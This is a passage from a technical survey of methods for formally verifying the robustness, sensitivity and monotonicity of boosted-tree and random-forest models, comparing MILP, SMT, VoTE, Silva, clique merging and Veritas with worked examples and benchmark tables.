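Interval arithmetic bounded this same expression by 3 when the model was written as a neural network. The ordering constraint gives a tighter bound here. Since $p_4$ and $p_5$ can't exceed $p_6$, the score is at most $-1 + 4p_6 - 3.5p_6 = -1 + 0.5p_6$, which is never above −0.5. That is the true maximum, so the relaxation is exact in this case and proves robustness without any splitting. The same argument works for every distance below 5.

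Other models are less convenient, even at a fixed distance. Consider three trees that return either +1 or −1:

- Tree A returns +1 if $x_1 < 5$ and $x_2 < 8$.
- Tree B returns +1 if $x_1 < 5$ and $x_2 \ge 8$.
- Tree C returns +1 if $x_1 \ge 5$.

Every input meets exactly one of these conditions, so the score is always −1. But if both comparisons are "half true", each tree can put half its weight on its +1 leaf and half on a −1 leaf. All three then return 0, and the relaxed maximum is 0. The ordering constraints can't prevent this, because they only relate comparisons of the same feature.

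Chen and colleagues measured the loss on real models. They computed each input's exact robust radius (the distance to the nearest counterexample) by MILP, and then a lower bound on it by relaxing every binary variable. The table gives averages for five of their nine datasets, with features scaled to the range from 0 to 1 and times per input:

| Dataset | Trees | Exact radius | Relaxed radius | Exact time | Relaxed time |
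|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.064 | 0.012 s | 0.009 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 23 s | 11.6 s |
| Forest cover | 80 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 355 s | 154 s |
| MNIST (all ten digits) | 200 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 367 s | 332 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 50 min |

The last three rows are averages over only 50 inputs because the solver was slow, while the others are averages over 500. Across all nine datasets, the relaxed radius was between an eighth and just under a third of the exact one, but computing it took 43% to 90% as long. The gap between the radii was even wider for models trained to be robust. For one such model, trained on MNIST, the exact radius was 0.264 and the relaxed one was 0.019.

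A bound that loses most of the radius and saves so little time isn't very useful by itself. However, Chen and colleagues relaxed the version of the problem that minimises distance, which also does badly on the three-tree example. Fixing the distance first and settling the comparisons that can't change within that distance might give a better bound, but they didn't test this.

The number of trees is a poor predictor of how long an exact solution takes. The HIGGS model has less than a third as many trees as the model for 2s and 6s, but it took about 180 times as long. Its trees are twice as deep, so it has up to 76,500 comparisons over only 28 features, and many thresholds probably lie close to any given input.

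Solving times can differ greatly even between models of the same size. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a second model on 2s and 6s, with 1,000 trees of depth 6, to withstand attacks that change a few pixels. The solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. Chen and colleagues used a different robust training method on the same two digits, for a model with the same number of trees and maximum depth, and exact solutions took 91.5 seconds on average. They measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, so the two problems aren't quite the same, but the way a model is trained clearly affects solving time.

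### Boosted trees as a logical formula

An SMT solver can handle the comparisons directly, without binary variables. VeriGB, the tool Einziger and colleagues built for their 2019 study, writes each tree as a list of alternatives, one for each path from the root to a leaf. Each alternative combines the conditions on the path with the leaf value. The full formula also defines the score as the sum of the trees' values, limits the inputs to those permitted, and includes the negation of the property to prove.

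For local robustness at (3, 3) with a distance of 3.5, the three-tree example becomes:

```
(x1 < 4 and t1 = 1)  or (x1 >= 4 and t1 = -2)
(x1 < 6 and t2 = -2) or (x1 >= 6 and t2 = 1.5)
(x2 < 8 and x1 < 5 and t3 = 0.5)
    or (x2 < 8 and x1 >= 5 and t3 = -0.5)
    or (x2 >= 8 and t3 = 3)
score = t1 + t2 + t3
-0.5 <= x1 <= 6.5
-0.5 <= x2 <= 6.5
score > 0
```

The solver reports that no values satisfy all of these conditions, so the property holds. During the search, it may try $t_1 = 1$ with $t_2 = 1.5$ and find that $x_1$ can't be both below 4 and at least 6. It then records this conflict as a rule and never tries the pair again. With a hundred trees, one such rule excludes every combination of leaves that includes both of these.

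VeriGB speeds this up in two ways. Before calling the solver, it deletes every path that no permitted input can follow, which in the example removes the leaf with value +3. It finds these paths simply by comparing each threshold with the permitted range. It also splits problems with several classes into separate runs. If the model recognises a digit as a 7, VeriGB starts nine runs in parallel, one for each other digit, to check whether that digit can get a higher sum than 7 does. The property holds if no run finds a counterexample, and a counterexample in one run stops the others.

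Einziger and colleagues used the solver Z3 with a limit of ten minutes per input, on a virtual machine with 36 cores. For one of their three datasets, which contains house sales, they trained models with 50 to 500 trees and depths of 3 to 10. They then asked whether changing six floor-area features by up to 160 square feet each could change the predicted price by more than $100,000. In tests on 200 houses, Z3 never timed out on models with fewer than 500 trees, but it timed out in 16% of cases at 500 trees.

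Digits were harder. These are some of the results for 200 MNIST images, when each pixel may change by 1 step on a scale of 256:

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

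At depth 8, going from 50 to 100 trees improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and left seven times as many images undecided. The share of images proved robust also fell, but this is weak evidence about the model's actual robustness because undecided images may also be robust. For the most accurate model, the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 15% to 75%.

The number of features that can change doesn't explain the differences among all three datasets. The houses had 6 and the digits had 784. The traffic signs had 3,072, along with 43 classes, yet only 1% of their cases ran out of time even for large models. Z3 proved 78% to 88% of the sign images robust to small changes. Einziger and colleagues don't explain why the signs were so much easier.

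VeriGB's developers describe their work as the first to verify boosted models. That seems too strong, because an optimal solution to the 2016 MILP already proves that no nearer counterexample exists. One advantage of VeriGB is that it doesn't need the margin of 0.0001, because an SMT solver such as Z3 uses exact fractions for this kind of arithmetic. Another is that users can add other logical conditions without reformulating them as linear inequalities.

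Listing every path separately also repeats many conditions. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) uses a nested formula instead. At each node, either the condition holds and so does the formula for the left branch, or the condition fails and the formula for the right branch holds. CAISAR's if-then-else terms have the same structure. For a full tree of depth 8, the list of paths contains 2,048 conditions and the nested formula contains 510.

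Devos and colleagues also handle timeouts by dividing the problem. Their program removes unreachable branches and runs the solver with a time limit. If the solver doesn't finish, the program splits the range of one feature at a threshold and starts again on each part. It chooses the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable across the two parts. The parts are independent, so different computers can work on them, and a user who stops early still knows which regions are safe.

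Counting leaves is only a rule of thumb. In the three-tree example at distance 3.5, splitting $x_1$ at any of 4, 5 or 6 makes four leaves unreachable. After a split at 5 or 6, the sum of the trees' highest remaining values is negative in both halves, which completes the proof. After a split at 4, the sum is 0 in the upper half, so the proof needs another step.

### Solver times since then

The 2016 and 2019 experiments are old, but the 2016 encoding is still in use. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) ran it with SCIP, an open-source solver, on six datasets, including credit, fraud and malware data. They verified models from eight training methods, using one processor core per run.

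Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. These times seem to be totals for a whole test set of up to about 2,000 rows, so they aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues' times per input. On any one dataset, models from the slowest training method took about 100 times as long to verify as those from the fastest.

Gerlach and colleagues varied the tree depth from 3 to 9 and the number of trees from 5 to 125. The running time grew "exponentially or with some large polynomial" in both. They call the growth exponential in their conclusion, but it's hard to tell the two apart over such a narrow range. They measured this only on random forests, so expecting the same growth for boosted trees is a plausible extrapolation.

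Boosted trees were about ten times faster to verify than most random forests. However, the models differed in size because the researchers tuned the depth and number of trees separately for each training method. They doubt that size explains the whole difference and suspect that the solver's problems also differ in structure between the two kinds of model. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's results for collision models of equal size also suggest that size is not the whole explanation.

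Gerlach and colleagues asked whether a counterexample exists within a fixed distance, which they describe as potentially much easier than finding the nearest one. When searching for suitable distances, they therefore set SCIP to concentrate on finding any valid solution. They also write that exact verification is generally possible for tree ensembles, unlike for state-of-the-art neural networks. That fits their own models, but the HIGGS results show that a general solver can spend an hour on a single input when the ensemble has a few hundred deep trees.

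## How do verifiers built for trees use boxes?

On the HIGGS model, a verifier written for trees can find a useful lower bound on the robust radius in under two seconds, while a MILP solver needed over an hour per input. Such verifiers work directly with the leaves' boxes instead of translating the model into equations or logical formulas. They rely on a property of boxes that most other shapes lack.

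### Why checking pairs is enough

If every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share at least one input, and their intersection is also a box. Chen and colleagues prove this as a lemma, and it can be checked one feature at a time. For each feature, the intersection runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. Those limits come from either one box or two overlapping boxes, so some value lies between them. Choosing such a value for every feature gives an input that lies in all the boxes.

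Unlike boxes, shapes with slanted edges can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. For example, any two of the conditions $x_1 \ge 1$, $x_2 \ge 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 < 2$ can hold together, but all three can't. A tree whose nodes combined several features in one test would produce regions like the third, so these tools normally require trees that test one feature per node.

The lemma also depends on the shape of the region of permitted inputs. When distance means the largest change to any feature, that region is a box, and a verifier can treat it as one more member of the collection. Under Euclidean distance the region is a ball, and the lemma fails. For example, the boxes $x_1 \ge 0.8$ and $x_2 \ge 0.8$ overlap each other, and each overlaps the ball of radius 1 around the origin, but no point lies in all three. The point in both boxes nearest the origin is (0.8, 0.8), at distance 1.13.

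For boosted trees, the lemma means that a choice of one leaf per tree is an output configuration exactly when every pair of those leaves overlaps. A model with 100 trees of 64 leaves each has about 20 million pairs of leaves from different trees, which a computer can check quickly, even though there are $64^{100}$ ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The hard part is finding the highest sum among the combinations whose pairs all overlap, and the tools differ mainly in how they search for it.

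### VoTE: listing the regions

VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built for their 2019 study, goes through the output configurations one by one. It starts with the permitted region as a single box and a running total of zero. VoTE splits the box using the first tree's tests and drops any side that is empty. When a piece reaches a leaf, VoTE adds the leaf's value to that piece's total and passes the piece to the next tree. After the last tree, each piece has an exact score, which a separate "property checker" accepts or rejects. VoTE stops at the first rejection and returns that piece as a counterexample.

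VoTE follows one piece through all the trees before returning to the others, and at each split it starts with the smaller piece. A smaller piece is more likely to conflict with later questions, so VoTE should find contradictions sooner. Compared with a fixed order, this made verification at most 1.5 times as fast for boosted models with six features and 2.8 to 12.1 times as fast on digit images.

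In the three-tree example at (3, 3) with a distance of 3.5, VoTE would use $T_1$ to split the range of $x_1$ at 4 and take the smaller piece, from 4 to 6.5, first. $T_2$ splits that piece at 6, and the part from 6 to 6.5 has a score of −1. VoTE then goes back to the part from 4 to 6, which $T_3$ splits at 5, giving scores of −3.5 and −4.5. The last piece, below 4, has a score of −0.5. All four scores are negative, so the model is locally robust.

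Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe VoTE as practical for data with few features and ensembles of up to 25 trees with depths of up to 20. That range comes from the collision models, which have six inputs. The depth of 20 applies only to random forests, because CatBoost, which trained the boosted models, allows a depth of at most 16. These are the times for the largest models, each checked on 3,000 test inputs with changes of up to 0.05 per feature:

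| Model | Trees | Depth | Ordinary training | Training with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 20 | 42 min | 14.8 h |
| Boosted trees | 25 | 15 | 8.5 min | 27 min |

Adding random noise to the training data made the forests robust on a larger share of inputs but much slower to verify. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that many branches in the original forests ended before reaching the maximum depth, which limited the number of combinations.

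The method scaled poorly on image data. When the researchers asked VoTE to list every region of the whole input space for a digit model with trees of depth 10, it finished for four trees, but they stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. The images have 784 pixels, so two trees often test different pixels. Their leaves therefore seldom contradict each other, and few combinations of leaves can be dropped from the list. To check robustness, the researchers allowed changes only inside a window of 5 by 5 pixels, which they moved across the image. With that restriction, VoTE checked a boosted model with 300 trees of depth 5 on about 10,500 images in 26 minutes.

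The 2019 version of VoTE could keep splitting a piece after further splits had become pointless. In the example, the piece from 4 to 6 has a total of −4 after $T_1$ and $T_2$, and $T_3$ can add at most 0.5, so there is no reason to split it again. VoTE already had a quick bound of this kind, but used it only as a separate first attempt for properties that limit the output's range. Its developers proposed combining the bound with the splitting, and the tool's successor does so. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) also defines the algorithm formally and adds ways to study systematically how the tool scales. Because the pieces are independent, the newer version can divide them among many processor cores.

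### Silva: stopping early

Silva, an earlier tool, also stops splitting when the bounds are enough to determine the answer. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) describes Silva's method as abstract interpretation, with boxes representing sets of inputs. Boxes stay exact as long as each question tests one feature. For questions that combine two features, such as whether $x_1 + x_2 \le 5$, Ranzato and Zanella suggest replacing boxes with octagons, which can have diagonal edges.

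Silva divides the permitted region into blocks and treats each one as follows:

1. It adds up the lowest and the highest leaf values within reach, which gives every class a range of possible scores.
2. It rules out any class whose highest score is below another class's lowest score.
3. If only the original class remains, the block is finished. If Silva has ruled out the original class, every input in the block is a counterexample and the search ends.
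4. Otherwise it splits the block along the next tree's leaves.

Suppose four classes have score ranges of 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4 in one block. The third class always scores at least 5, so the second and fourth can't win, but the first still can. If the original class is the first or the third, Silva has to split the block.

In the three-tree example, the score for the whole region lies between −4.5 and 3, so Silva splits the region with $T_1$. Below 4, the score is exactly −0.5, so that block needs no more splitting. From 4 to 6.5, the score lies between −4.5 and 0, so a tie at 0 is still possible. Silva then uses $T_2$ to split this block at 6, and the score is negative in both parts. Silva never splits on $T_3$ and needs three blocks, while the 2019 version of VoTE needs four. Stopping early can save far more work when there are hundreds of trees.

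Ranzato and Zanella compared the two tools on all 10,000 MNIST test images, with changes of up to 1 step in every pixel at once. These are the total times for boosted models:

| Trees | Depth | Silva | VoTE (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 s | 5 s |
| 75 | 10 | 6 s | 116 s |
| 100 | 10 | 147 s | 974 s |
| 150 | 10 | 2.6 h | more than 7 h |

Silva had a limit of one minute per image for the largest model and left up to 0.8% of the images undecided. With 100 trees, it took about 0.01 seconds per image on average but 33 seconds for the hardest one.

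Boosted trees can also take longer to verify than forests, as they did on a second dataset with 48 measurements from electric motors. A forest with 25 trees of depth 10 took 63 seconds for 10,000 inputs. A boosted model with 25 trees of only depth 7 took 8,203 seconds, and one input alone took about 23 minutes. Ranzato and Zanella suspect that CatBoost's design is responsible. CatBoost uses the same split at every node on a level, so each tree has a full set of leaves and more of them can be reached. Results for boosted trees may therefore depend on the library that trained them.

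### Two verifiers that disagreed

In the same comparison, Silva found 17.8% of the images robust and VoTE found 14.2% for forests with 50 trees of depth 5. Ranzato and Zanella couldn't explain such differences. Part of the gap may be because they trained a separate model for each tool with the same settings, and the two models' accuracies differed slightly.

But that was only part of the explanation. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* (Törnblom, 2020), a project at Linköping University, compared the tools again and found that they reported different robustness. The differences led to the discovery of bugs in both tools.

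Törnblom's summary doesn't describe the bugs, so it is unclear whether either tool had "proved" false properties. The episode is worrying because Ranzato and Zanella had proved Silva's algorithm sound and complete, but their proof doesn't cover the roughly 5,000 lines of C that implement it. Comparing two verifiers that solve the same problem with independent code is an easy safeguard. For trees, a user can also check any counterexample by running it through the original model. A false proof has no such simple test, so a second verifier's agreement is most valuable when the answer is "robust".

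### Leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues turn the search into a graph problem. They draw a vertex for every leaf that some permitted input can reach, and an edge between two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an edge. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique contains at most one leaf from each tree. By the lemma, the cliques with one leaf from every tree are exactly the output configurations within the permitted distance. They call these maximum cliques, because no clique can be larger. The model is locally robust if none of these cliques has leaf values whose sum has the wrong sign.

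Within a distance of 3.5 from (3, 3), the three-tree example has six reachable leaves, two per tree, and 9 of the 12 possible edges. The three missing edges would join leaves that contradict each other, such as $T_1$'s leaf +1 and $T_2$'s leaf +1.5. The remaining edges form four triangles, one for each region that VoTE lists.

The graph form gives a more precise answer to how hard verification can get. With $K$ trees, at most $n$ leaves per tree and $d$ features, exact verification takes

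$$\min\{O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\}$$

steps, where the $O$ leaves out constant factors. The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The second counts the cells into which the thresholds divide the input space. At most $Kn$ boxes, with two ends each per feature, give roughly $2Kn$ intervals per feature.

For 100 trees with 64 leaves each, the first term is enormous, but with two features the second is only about 164 million. The second term grows to about $4 \times 10^{24}$ with six features and about $10^{115}$ with the 28 features of HIGGS, so the guarantee quickly stops being useful as features are added. It still helps explain why VoTE could handle the collision data but not images.

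### Merging trees level by level

For larger problems, Chen and colleagues compute an upper bound on the score and tighten it in stages. They start with the tree-by-tree sum, then merge the trees in small groups. For a group of two, the algorithm lists every overlapping pair of leaves and replaces each pair with a single vertex, whose box is the overlap and whose value is the sum of the two leaf values. The result looks like a tree with more leaves, so the algorithm can merge groups in the same way. At every level, adding up the highest value in each group gives an upper bound.

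In the example, $T_1$ and $T_2$ have three overlapping pairs. They are worth −1 for $x_1 < 4$, −4 for $x_1$ from 4 to 6, and −0.5 for $x_1 \ge 6$. The bound changes as follows:

| Groups | Highest values | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ separate | 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 | 3 |
| $T_1$ merged with $T_2$ | −0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
| All three merged | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The bound of 0 is still too high because it combines −0.5, which requires $x_1 \ge 6$, with $T_3$'s +0.5, which requires $x_1 < 5$. The last merge rules out this impossible combination and makes the bound exact.

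Chen and colleagues also propose a faster way to tighten the bound at any level. It arranges the trees in a row and finds the highest-valued path that takes one leaf from each, checking only that neighbouring leaves overlap. In the example this gives −0.5 without any merging. In general the bound can be too high, because leaves that aren't neighbours on the path may not overlap. One path in the example goes through $T_1$'s +1, $T_2$'s −2 and $T_3$'s −0.5, although the +1 and −0.5 leaves can't occur together.

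A complete merge takes exponential time in the worst case, but you can stop after any level and still have a sound bound. The program finds a robust radius by repeating the calculation at ten distances, increasing the distance after each proof and decreasing it after each failure. In 2019, Chen and colleagues stopped after a few levels and compared the result with MILP. On MNIST, merging took 5.1 seconds per image, 71 times faster than MILP, and the ratio of its average radius to the exact one was 1.00. On HIGGS, it took 1.3 seconds, 3,163 times faster, with a ratio of 0.79. The lowest ratio among the nine datasets was 0.66, for web spam. Relaxing the MILP gave ratios of at most about a third.

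The ratio of 1.00 doesn't show that merging found the exact radius for every image. It compares an average over 500 images with an exact average over only 50, and both round to 0.011.

### Veritas: searching the best candidates first

Most of the work in merging goes into combinations that could never have a high score. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos and colleagues introduced Veritas, a tool that avoids this by using A\*, a search method best known from route planning. A\* always continues from the most promising partial solution.

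A partial solution, or state, is a choice of leaves from the first few trees whose boxes all overlap. Veritas gives each state $s$ the score

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. For each remaining tree, Veritas finds the highest value among the leaves whose boxes overlap the state's box, and $h$ is the sum of these maxima.

The estimate $h$ is never too low. However you complete the state, the leaf you choose from each remaining tree must overlap the state's box, so it is one of the leaves over which Veritas took the maximum. Adding a leaf can only shrink the box, so $f$ never rises. The highest $f$ among the waiting states is therefore always an upper bound on the model's score. When the state with the highest $f$ is complete, no other state can lead to a higher score, so the search has found the exact maximum.

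The three-tree example at distance 3.5 takes two steps:

| State expanded | New states | $g + h = f$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | empty state | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| empty state | $T_1 = +1$ | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | |
| | $T_1 = -2$ | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 |
| $T_1 = -2$ | $T_1 = -2$, $T_2 = -2$ | −4 + 0.5 = −3.5 | |
| | $T_1 = -2$, $T_2 = +1.5$ | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | −0.5 |

The bound falls from 3 to 0 and then to −0.5, which proves robustness. The best remaining state is $T_1 = +1$, where $x_1$ is below 4 and the other two trees can return only −2 and +0.5, so its score of −0.5 is the true maximum.

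An upper bound can only prove robustness. To refute it, Veritas needs a complete state, which gives an actual input and so a lower bound on the maximum. Veritas finds complete states sooner by multiplying $h$ by a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, which makes the search favour states that already include many trees. The lower bound improves as $\varepsilon$ rises towards 1. A user can stop the search at any time and see how far apart the upper and lower bounds are.

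Devos and colleagues state that the true maximum is at most the score of the input found, divided by $\varepsilon$, but this is wrong for negative scores. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the search finds the score −0.5, so the bound is −1, which is below the true maximum. Adding a constant to each tree's leaf values so that none is negative would fix this. The mistake probably has little effect in practice, because they prefer the upper bounds from the ordinary search.

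### How much faster is it?

In the 2020 preprint, Devos and colleagues trained a boosted MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit. They then ran 1,260 searches for the smallest change to an image that would make the model prefer a particular wrong digit. Each search had ten steps, for a total of 12,600 bound calculations. Veritas found a tighter upper bound than merging in every calculation. It reached merging's best bound sooner in 98% of them, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

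However, the tighter bounds changed the resulting radius in only 15.5% of the searches. Devos and colleagues also ran merging until it finished or reached its limit of 10 seconds or 4 gigabytes of memory, whereas Chen and colleagues had stopped it after a few levels. The last levels take by far the longest, so this setup makes merging look slower than it is when stopped early.

The version Devos and colleagues published in 2021 replaces this test with a more balanced one. It uses seven datasets, the numbers of trees and depths from Chen and colleagues' experiments, and a newer MILP solver for the exact radius. "Tightness" in this table is the average radius as a share of the exact one, and the times are averages per input:

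| Dataset | MILP time | Merging tightness | Merging time | Veritas tightness | Veritas time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 37 s | 56.9% | 2.9 s | 99.2% | 0.5 s |
| HIGGS | 44 min | 46.3% | 2.9 s | 88.1% | 1.5 s |
| MNIST | 30 s | 83.5% | 4.3 s | 85.5% | 2.2 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 85 s | 86.8% | 0.25 s | 90.8% | 6.5 s |
| Web spam | 36 s | 68.5% | 1.2 s | 94.7% | 1.3 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.66 s | 91.7% | 0.07 s | 95.1% | 1.6 s |

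Veritas had a tighter bound than merging on all seven datasets but was faster on only four. On the 2s and 6s, MILP was exact and also faster than Veritas, even though the model for that dataset has 1,000 trees. Devos and colleagues couldn't explain why MILP did so well.

The table's figures also differ from the 2019 results. On MNIST, merging was 7 times faster than MILP, down from 71 times, and it recovered 83.5% of the exact radius. On HIGGS, its tightness fell from 79% to 46%. Devos and colleagues retuned the learning rate, so the models weren't identical, and the two studies used different inputs. Still, much of the original speed advantage came from a slow baseline. Devos and colleagues say that current solvers do better than earlier papers reported, and that exact results may sometimes be worth the extra time.

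Veritas is useful more because users can choose when to stop it than because it is fast. On ten forest-cover inputs, merging took 0.43 seconds on average when it stopped after two levels and 11 seconds after three, with no setting in between. With four levels, it ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory and returned nothing. Veritas never used more than 150 megabytes, and its bounds improve continuously as it runs. MILP solvers also report bounds as they run, but these stay loose almost to the end. Stopping each MILP run when its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved 12 minutes out of a total of 114 hours.

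Devos and colleagues left VoTE and Silva out of these comparisons because the two tools check a fixed distance and don't search for the radius. That is not a strong reason, since Chen and colleagues' ten-step search works with any verifier that checks a fixed distance.

### Searching without a starting input

The search does not require the permitted region to be small or to surround a particular input. In the 2020 preprint, Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets. Each problem limited some features to random ranges, and the task was to find the model's highest score within those ranges. The models had 25 to 500 trees, and the time limit was 30 seconds per problem. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as merging did.

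Users can also add conditions that aren't boxes, such as a limit on how many features may change. Veritas discards a state as soon as no input in its box can meet the conditions. One of the models in the 2021 paper uses the words in a YouTube video's title and description to predict its number of views. Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude, which probably reflects the model's weaknesses more than actual viewing patterns.

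Another example involved a model that estimates the chance that a football shot leads to a goal. When Veritas searched for the best places to shoot from outside the penalty area, it returned some sensible positions in front of the goal, but also some near the corner flags. The training data contained 11 shots from within 5 metres of the corners, and 8 of them were goals. Devos and colleagues suspect that the labellers recorded kicks from there as passes unless they went in or forced a save. The model had learned this labelling habit, and a test on ordinary shots would probably not have revealed it.

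### Extensions and current use

The main extension of Veritas handles models with more than two classes. Earlier tools compare the classes in pairs, as VeriGB does when it starts one run for each wrong digit. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) prove in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that this can fail when an attacker wants the model to predict one particular class. In their example, a random forest gives three classes the scores 15, 6 and 18 for one input and 16, 20 and 8 for another. The first class beats the second on one input and the third on the other, so both pairwise searches succeed. But the first class doesn't beat both on any single input, so the attack is impossible.

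On benchmark datasets, the pairwise method reportedly gave wrong results 7% to 30% of the time. Local robustness doesn't have this problem, because a single successful pair is enough to refute it. For targeted attacks, the new version changes $h$ so that the search considers all classes together. It combines the highest values still possible for the target class with the lowest still possible for each rival.

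The 2024 paper also describes a more flexible form of the search, in which a tree counts as resolved once only one of its leaves is reachable within the state's box. In the three-tree example, choosing $T_1 = +1$ immediately resolves the other two trees, so the search doesn't need to add their leaves one at a time.

Other researchers have started to use Veritas as a component. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues check whether a system that chooses its actions with a tree ensemble can reach an unsafe state. They adapted a method for neural networks by replacing its SMT queries with queries to Veritas.

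No newer tool seems to have replaced this group for local robustness. Kumar's overview from March 2026 still lists the 2016 MILP encoding, the clique method, Veritas and VoTE as the main approaches. The latest work it mentions combines MILP and SMT and handles 800 trees, but it addresses how sensitive a model is to particular features, not local robustness. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) continues this line of work. In two of the most recent applied studies, Gerlach and colleagues and Kumar used general-purpose solvers, the former MILP and the latter SMT. Both wanted exact answers, and Kumar's properties were physical rules that are easy to write as logical formulas.

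There also seems to be no published comparison of VoTE, Silva, merging, Veritas and a current MILP solver on the same models. The 2021 experiments are still the best guide to relative speed, although their MILP times are probably out of date.

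## Which properties beyond local robustness can be verified?

Verifiers can also prove properties that compare inputs anywhere in the input space, for example that changing an applicant's gender alone never changes a loan decision. Other tools measure how much of the input space violates such a property, or check a system that makes a long series of decisions.

Local robustness covers only the neighbourhoods of the inputs that someone chose to check. Suppose a model has six features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and a bank proves the model robust within a distance of 0.05 of 3,000 inputs. Each neighbourhood takes up at most $0.1^6$, or a millionth, of the input space, so all 3,000 together cover at most 0.3% of it. The proofs don't cover a new customer unless that customer closely resembles one of the 3,000.

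### Properties that compare inputs

A model is sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features, by any amount, can change the class. Individual fairness in its simplest form means that the model isn't sensitive to protected features such as gender or age. A model is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with the others fixed, never lowers the score. A lender might want its model to be monotonic in income.

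Here is how the three-tree example does on several such properties:

| Property | Permitted difference between inputs | Violation | Three-tree example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at (3, 3) | Any feature, up to $\varepsilon$ from (3, 3) | Different class | Holds for $\varepsilon$ below 5 |
| Global robustness | Any feature, up to $\varepsilon$, anywhere | Different class | Fails for every $\varepsilon$ above 0 |
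| Insensitivity to $x_2$ | Only $x_2$, by any amount | Different class | Fails: (3, 3) and (3, 8) |
| Monotonicity in $x_2$ | Only $x_2$, upwards | Lower score | Holds |
| Monotonicity in $x_1$ | Only $x_1$, upwards | Lower score | Fails: (3, 9) scores +2, (5, 9) scores −1 |

A model that never tests gender automatically passes this kind of fairness check, even if it penalises an occupation that mostly women have. Devos and colleagues therefore include proxies for protected features in the question, but someone still has to decide which features are proxies.

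Almost every useful model fails global robustness. If the decision depends on a continuous feature, two inputs just either side of the boundary get different classes. Zhao and colleagues use a weaker version, first proposed for neural networks, that applies only to inputs the model classifies with confidence above some level $\kappa$. This works well for a continuous model, whose confidence falls to one half at the boundary. It may help less with boosted trees, because their scores jump. In the three-tree example, the model gives (3, 8) an 88% probability of being positive but classifies (3, 7.999) as negative, so the pair violates even the weaker property with $\kappa = 0.8$.

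### Two copies of the model in one query

When a solver checks local robustness, it knows one of the two inputs. For sensitivity it has to find both, so the formula contains the trees twice, once for each input. The copies share the features that have to stay the same. To ask whether $x_2$ alone can change the class in the three-tree example when $x_1 = 3$, let $a$ and $b$ be the two values of $x_2$ and write $F$ for the score:

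```
x1 = 3
F(x1, a) < 0
F(x1, b) > 0
```

Only $T_3$ can differ between the two copies, because $T_1$ and $T_2$ don't test $x_2$ and return +1 and −2 in both. With $a = 3$, $T_3$ returns +0.5 and the score is −0.5. With $b = 8$, it returns +3 and the score is +2. So the answer is yes, and 8 is the lowest value of $x_2$ that makes the class positive. At $x_1 = 5$ the same query has no solution, because the only possible scores, −4.5 and −1, are both negative. Deleting the line that fixes $x_1$ turns this into a question about the whole model.

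For monotonicity in $x_1$, the copies would share $x_2$ instead, and the query would ask for a higher $x_1$ with a lower score.

A related query can explain a single decision. At (3, 3), the score stays negative for every value of $x_1$ as long as $x_2 = 3$, so the value of $x_2$ alone guarantees the decision. Fixing only $x_1 = 3$ doesn't guarantee it. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, note that explanation and sensitivity are related, but that an explanation concerns one input, whereas sensitivity concerns all of them.

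### Verifying sensitivity

Some changes of class matter more than others. Ahmad and colleagues therefore add a margin $p$, so that one input must have a probability of at least $0.5 + p$ and the other at most $0.5 - p$. In terms of scores, one must be at least $\delta$ and the other at most $-\delta$, where

$$\delta = \log\frac{0.5+p}{0.5-p}.$$

For $p = 0.15$, $\delta$ is about 0.62. The pair (3, 3) and (3, 8) no longer counts, because −0.5 is too close to zero. The three-tree model is still sensitive to $x_2$, since the scores at (6, 3) and (6, 8) are −1 and +2.5.

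Their tool, SensPB, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of yes-or-no variables. Some of the variables record whether a feature is below a threshold, and the others record which nodes of each tree the input reaches. Each leaf's variable is weighted by the leaf's value. The three-tree query needs five threshold variables: three for $x_1$, which the copies share, and one per copy for $x_2$.

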